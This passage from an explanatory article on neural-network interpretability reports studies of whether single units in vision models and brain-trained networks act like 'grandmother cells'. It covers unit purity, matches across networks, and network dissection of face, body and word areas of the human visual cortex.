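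The purity test covers only each unit's strongest responses. GPT-5.4's descriptions had some predictive value, and using them it identified with 79.2 per cent accuracy which of ten new pictures activated a unit, but it only had to distinguish very strong responses from weak ones. The trend towards more matched units in larger networks also isn't universal. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, showed no clear increase, perhaps because its training constrains the intermediate layers.

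Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, also found that more interpretable units were more likely to have close counterparts in other networks. This held in all 12 comparisons among VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. They also proved that, under strict conditions, training makes each unit represent exactly one of the variables that generated the data. The variables must be sparse and never negative, the layer must have as many units as there are variables, and the units must have no negative activations and as little activity as possible. With too few units, the best solution usually distorts the variables. They offer the proof as a possible explanation for grandmother cells, but the variables could be properties such as stripiness rather than individual people.

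Typical units in current networks are still far from being grandmother cells. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters who didn't know which was which found single neurons less interpretable than sparse-autoencoder features in every layer. An automated pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had a success rate of only 28 per cent for single neurons.

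Richer training data seems to make some units more abstract. Goh and colleagues think this comes from the captions, because matching images to text requires the image-processing part of the model to represent topics as well as shapes. An early version of CLIP that learned to generate text instead of matching it had similar units. Greater exclusivity is harder to attribute to captions, since matched units were also purer in larger DINOv2 models, which were trained without captions. Abstraction may work against exclusivity, because if a unit responds to a person's face, name and hats, other people can activate it in more ways.

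Defining "one thing" also becomes harder. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds to "airplane" and "airport" in both pictures and text. These could count as two concepts or as one broader concept, air travel.

### Dissecting models of the visual cortex

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, used network dissection to study the selectivity of the human brain. They trained convolutional networks from random weights, without labels, to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each network predicted the activity of the voxels in one area of the higher visual cortex. Voxels are the small blocks of tissue that a scan can distinguish. They then converted each voxel's prediction into a unit with an activation map and dissected it, using the usual IoU cut-off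 of 0.04.

The units mostly fit what neuroscientists already believed about each area. Those for the fusiform face area matched heads, those for a body area matched people, and those for a word area matched signboards. In an area that responds to places, many units matched windows. Units in untrained networks of the same design matched sky, grass and road, probably because of their colours.

The face network, which was trained on brain activity, had a median IoU with heads of 0.125, and some units reached 0.20. The best head unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's million labelled photographs reached 0.15. Training on brain activity can therefore produce units that are more selective for heads than training on labelled photographs does.

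Khosla and Wehbe then removed every photograph of a person from the training set. The face network still had 1,935 units that matched heads, down from 2,192, though the median IoU fell to about 0.08. Removing photographs of animals as well didn't change the overall result. They conclude that the face area responds to visual patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere. A unit can therefore match heads without having learned from any, like the pool-table unit in the bird network.

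When the researchers trained a network on a much larger part of the visual cortex, only a few categories, mainly faces, bodies, text and food, had many selective voxels. They take this as evidence against voxels dedicated to the thousands of other concepts they tested. The result provides little evidence about single neurons, because a voxel combines the activity of a very large number of them. A neuron that responded to one person would barely affect the voxel's overall activity if its neighbours responded to other people.

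Information about individual people was also not confined to the face area. A classifier using the face network's predictions told 20 people apart with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 to 80 per cent for the networks of the other three areas.
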